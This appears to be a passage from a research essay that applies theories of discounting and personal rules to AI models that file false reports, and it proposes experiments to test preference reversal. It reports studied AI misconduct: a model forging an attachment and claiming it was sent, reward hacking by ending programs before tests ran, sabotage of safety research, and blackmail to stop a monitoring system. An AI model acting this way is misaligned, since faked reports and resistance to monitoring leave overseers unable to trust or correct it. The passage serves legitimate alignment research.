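Some evidence from inside models suggests that they can take on something like a character. Lu and colleagues could alter the harmful choices by adjusting a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating, although that version gave no misaligned answers on the study's main measure. Neither result establishes that a threat of dismissal alone brings out such a character.

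The simplest explanation may be that training has rewarded false reports. Zhang and colleagues describe two attempts to forward an email with a label for returning a cabinet. The attachment was unreadable, and one model told the user so. The other wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second attempt received the higher score for completing the task.

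A developer who trained models on such scores would reward the forgery. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that imperfect scores and enough training are sufficient to make otherwise well-behaved models cheat. If that is what happened, the model never had a long-run preference for honesty, and the added pressure just makes a task look more like those in which only the score counted.

### What a training objective implies about delay

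In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that behaviour that earned a high score becomes more likely. The standard objective adds up the rewards *r* at successive steps, each discounted by a constant factor γ:

$$G = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots$$

This is exponential discounting, with γ in place of δ, so Strotz's result applies. Suppose that a false report earns 60 points immediately and an honest one earns 100 points ten steps later. If γ is 0.99, the honest report is worth 90.4, more than the false one. A hundred steps earlier, the false report is worth 22.0 and the honest one 33.1, which is the same ratio. If γ is 0.9, the honest report is worth only 34.9 when the false one is due, and it is also worth less than the false one at every earlier step.

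Developers also often give a single score to a finished answer, without discounting for the steps inside it. That corresponds to a γ of 1, so 100 points always beat 60. A model that had learned any of these objectives perfectly would either plan to be honest or plan to deceive from the beginning, and would have no reason to switch partway.

Trained models don't match their training objectives perfectly, though. They learn from human writing before anyone scores them, and the models in the marshmallow experiments may have been reproducing what people write about giving in to temptation. Training tasks are also usually shorter than the longest jobs people later give models, so the scores may never have shaped how a model treats a very distant payoff.

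A limit on the number of steps could produce something that looks like a preference reversal. If models that ran out of steps scored better by faking a result than by admitting failure, training would favour honest work early in a task and faking near the end. The model's behaviour would then depend on how close the end was, even though the training objective contained no hyperbolic discounting.

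### Does anything in a model work like a personal rule?

The nearest parallel is a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers, described in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to much wider misconduct, including sabotage of safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread in the same way. This is a little like what can happen when someone who has given up alcohol has a glass on New Year's Eve. If she counts it as a lapse, she may give up on sobriety altogether, as in the abstinence violation effect, but if she has a good excuse, her rule may survive.

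Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. It could pass these tests by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

They then tested the model for other kinds of misconduct. In one test, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct increased only in the runs where the model had learned to cheat. When the training instructions had described cheating as acceptable, the model's misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from such permission.

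Their main experiment bears more directly on Ainslie. They tried to supply the excuse in advance by training models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the models spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debate and judged their own cheating more kindly. The misconduct still spread, and on a combined scale these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents or any permission.

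On Ainslie's account, an excuse protects a rule through what a person believes about her lapse. Here the belief the model expressed gave no protection, but a sentence in the training instructions did. Jose and Stastny suspect that the new belief was shallow, and that an older association between cheating and other misconduct remained underneath. If so, a deeper belief might still work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the permission effect without appealing to self-interpretation. The added sentence ties the cheating to instructions that allow it, so less of it carries over to situations without those instructions.

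The cheating is also unlike a lapse in a more basic way, because the model had made no resolution for it to break. The misconduct spread because training altered the model, and this would happen even if the model had no expectations about its own behaviour. In Holton's terms, the cheating was a cause of the later misconduct, whatever else it may have indicated. Most importantly, a personal rule is meant to hold someone back beforehand, and nothing suggests that the prospect of wider misconduct made the model less likely to cheat.

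Training does join choices together in one sense, since a single adjustment can change a model's behaviour in many situations. But the model doesn't join them itself, just as Ainslie and Monterosso's rats didn't decide that one press would determine three rewards. The experimenters decided that.

Something closer to self-prediction could arise within one long task. A model produces each new step from a record that includes its own earlier steps, so a false report early in the task might make another more likely later. To test whether this restrains the model, researchers could ask it beforehand how likely it is to report honestly later if its first report is honest, and how likely if its first report is false. These estimates would correspond to *p* and *q* in the betting model. The researchers could then tell some models that they will keep the record and others that a fresh copy without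 the record will take over. If the models stake anything on their first report, those that expect to keep the record should be more honest in that report, provided the chance of detection is the same in both groups.

### Varying only the number of steps before the payoff

A direct test of reversal can use dated rewards, as in the proposed test with points, but make a false report the way to get the smaller one. Suppose a model has run a software check and the check has failed. A false report will bring a modest reward as soon as the report is due, and an honest report will bring a larger one ten steps later. The model knows the result, both rewards and both dates from the start. Both rewards are certain, because otherwise a longer delay would also mean a greater risk of losing them.

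The experimenters would first need a reward that changes the model's behaviour. They could look for one that produces false reports in roughly half of the runs when it is immediate. Grok 4.5 on Xu and colleagues' long tasks would be useless, because its rate of false reports under inducement was already almost 100 percent.

Every model would then do the same amount of routine work before choosing which report to file. The false report would bring a reward immediately for some models and after 10, 50 or 100 more steps for others. Every group would also need the same number of steps left in the task after the choice. Otherwise, a model that had learned to fake results near the end of a task would seem to be responding to how soon the reward came. A second version could replace the reward with a threat of dismissal that takes effect after the same intervals.

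| What produces the false reports | Expected result as the payoff gets closer |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | more false reports, with the steepest rise just before the payoff |
| Exponential discounting or none | no change |
| Behaviour learned for particular situations, or role-play | no change, unless a short countdown is itself a cue |
| Training that rewarded faking near the end of a task | no change, because the end is equally far away in every group |

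The countdown is the weak point, since a model may have learned from human writing that people cut corners when time is short. The experimenters could test this with an equally prominent countdown to an event unrelated to the reward. If false reports also increased with that countdown, urgency in the text would be the better explanation.

A difference between groups would still be only a static reversal. To show a dynamic reversal, the same model would have to choose honesty while both rewards were far away, then switch to the false report when the first reward was due, without any new information. The experimenters would then offer it another pair of distant rewards to see whether it returned to honesty. They could also let it commit to the honest report early, with no penalty or other benefit for doing so. A model that did commit early, but filed false reports when it didn't have that option,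 would be acting much like the pigeons that pecked a key to keep the small portion of grain from being offered.
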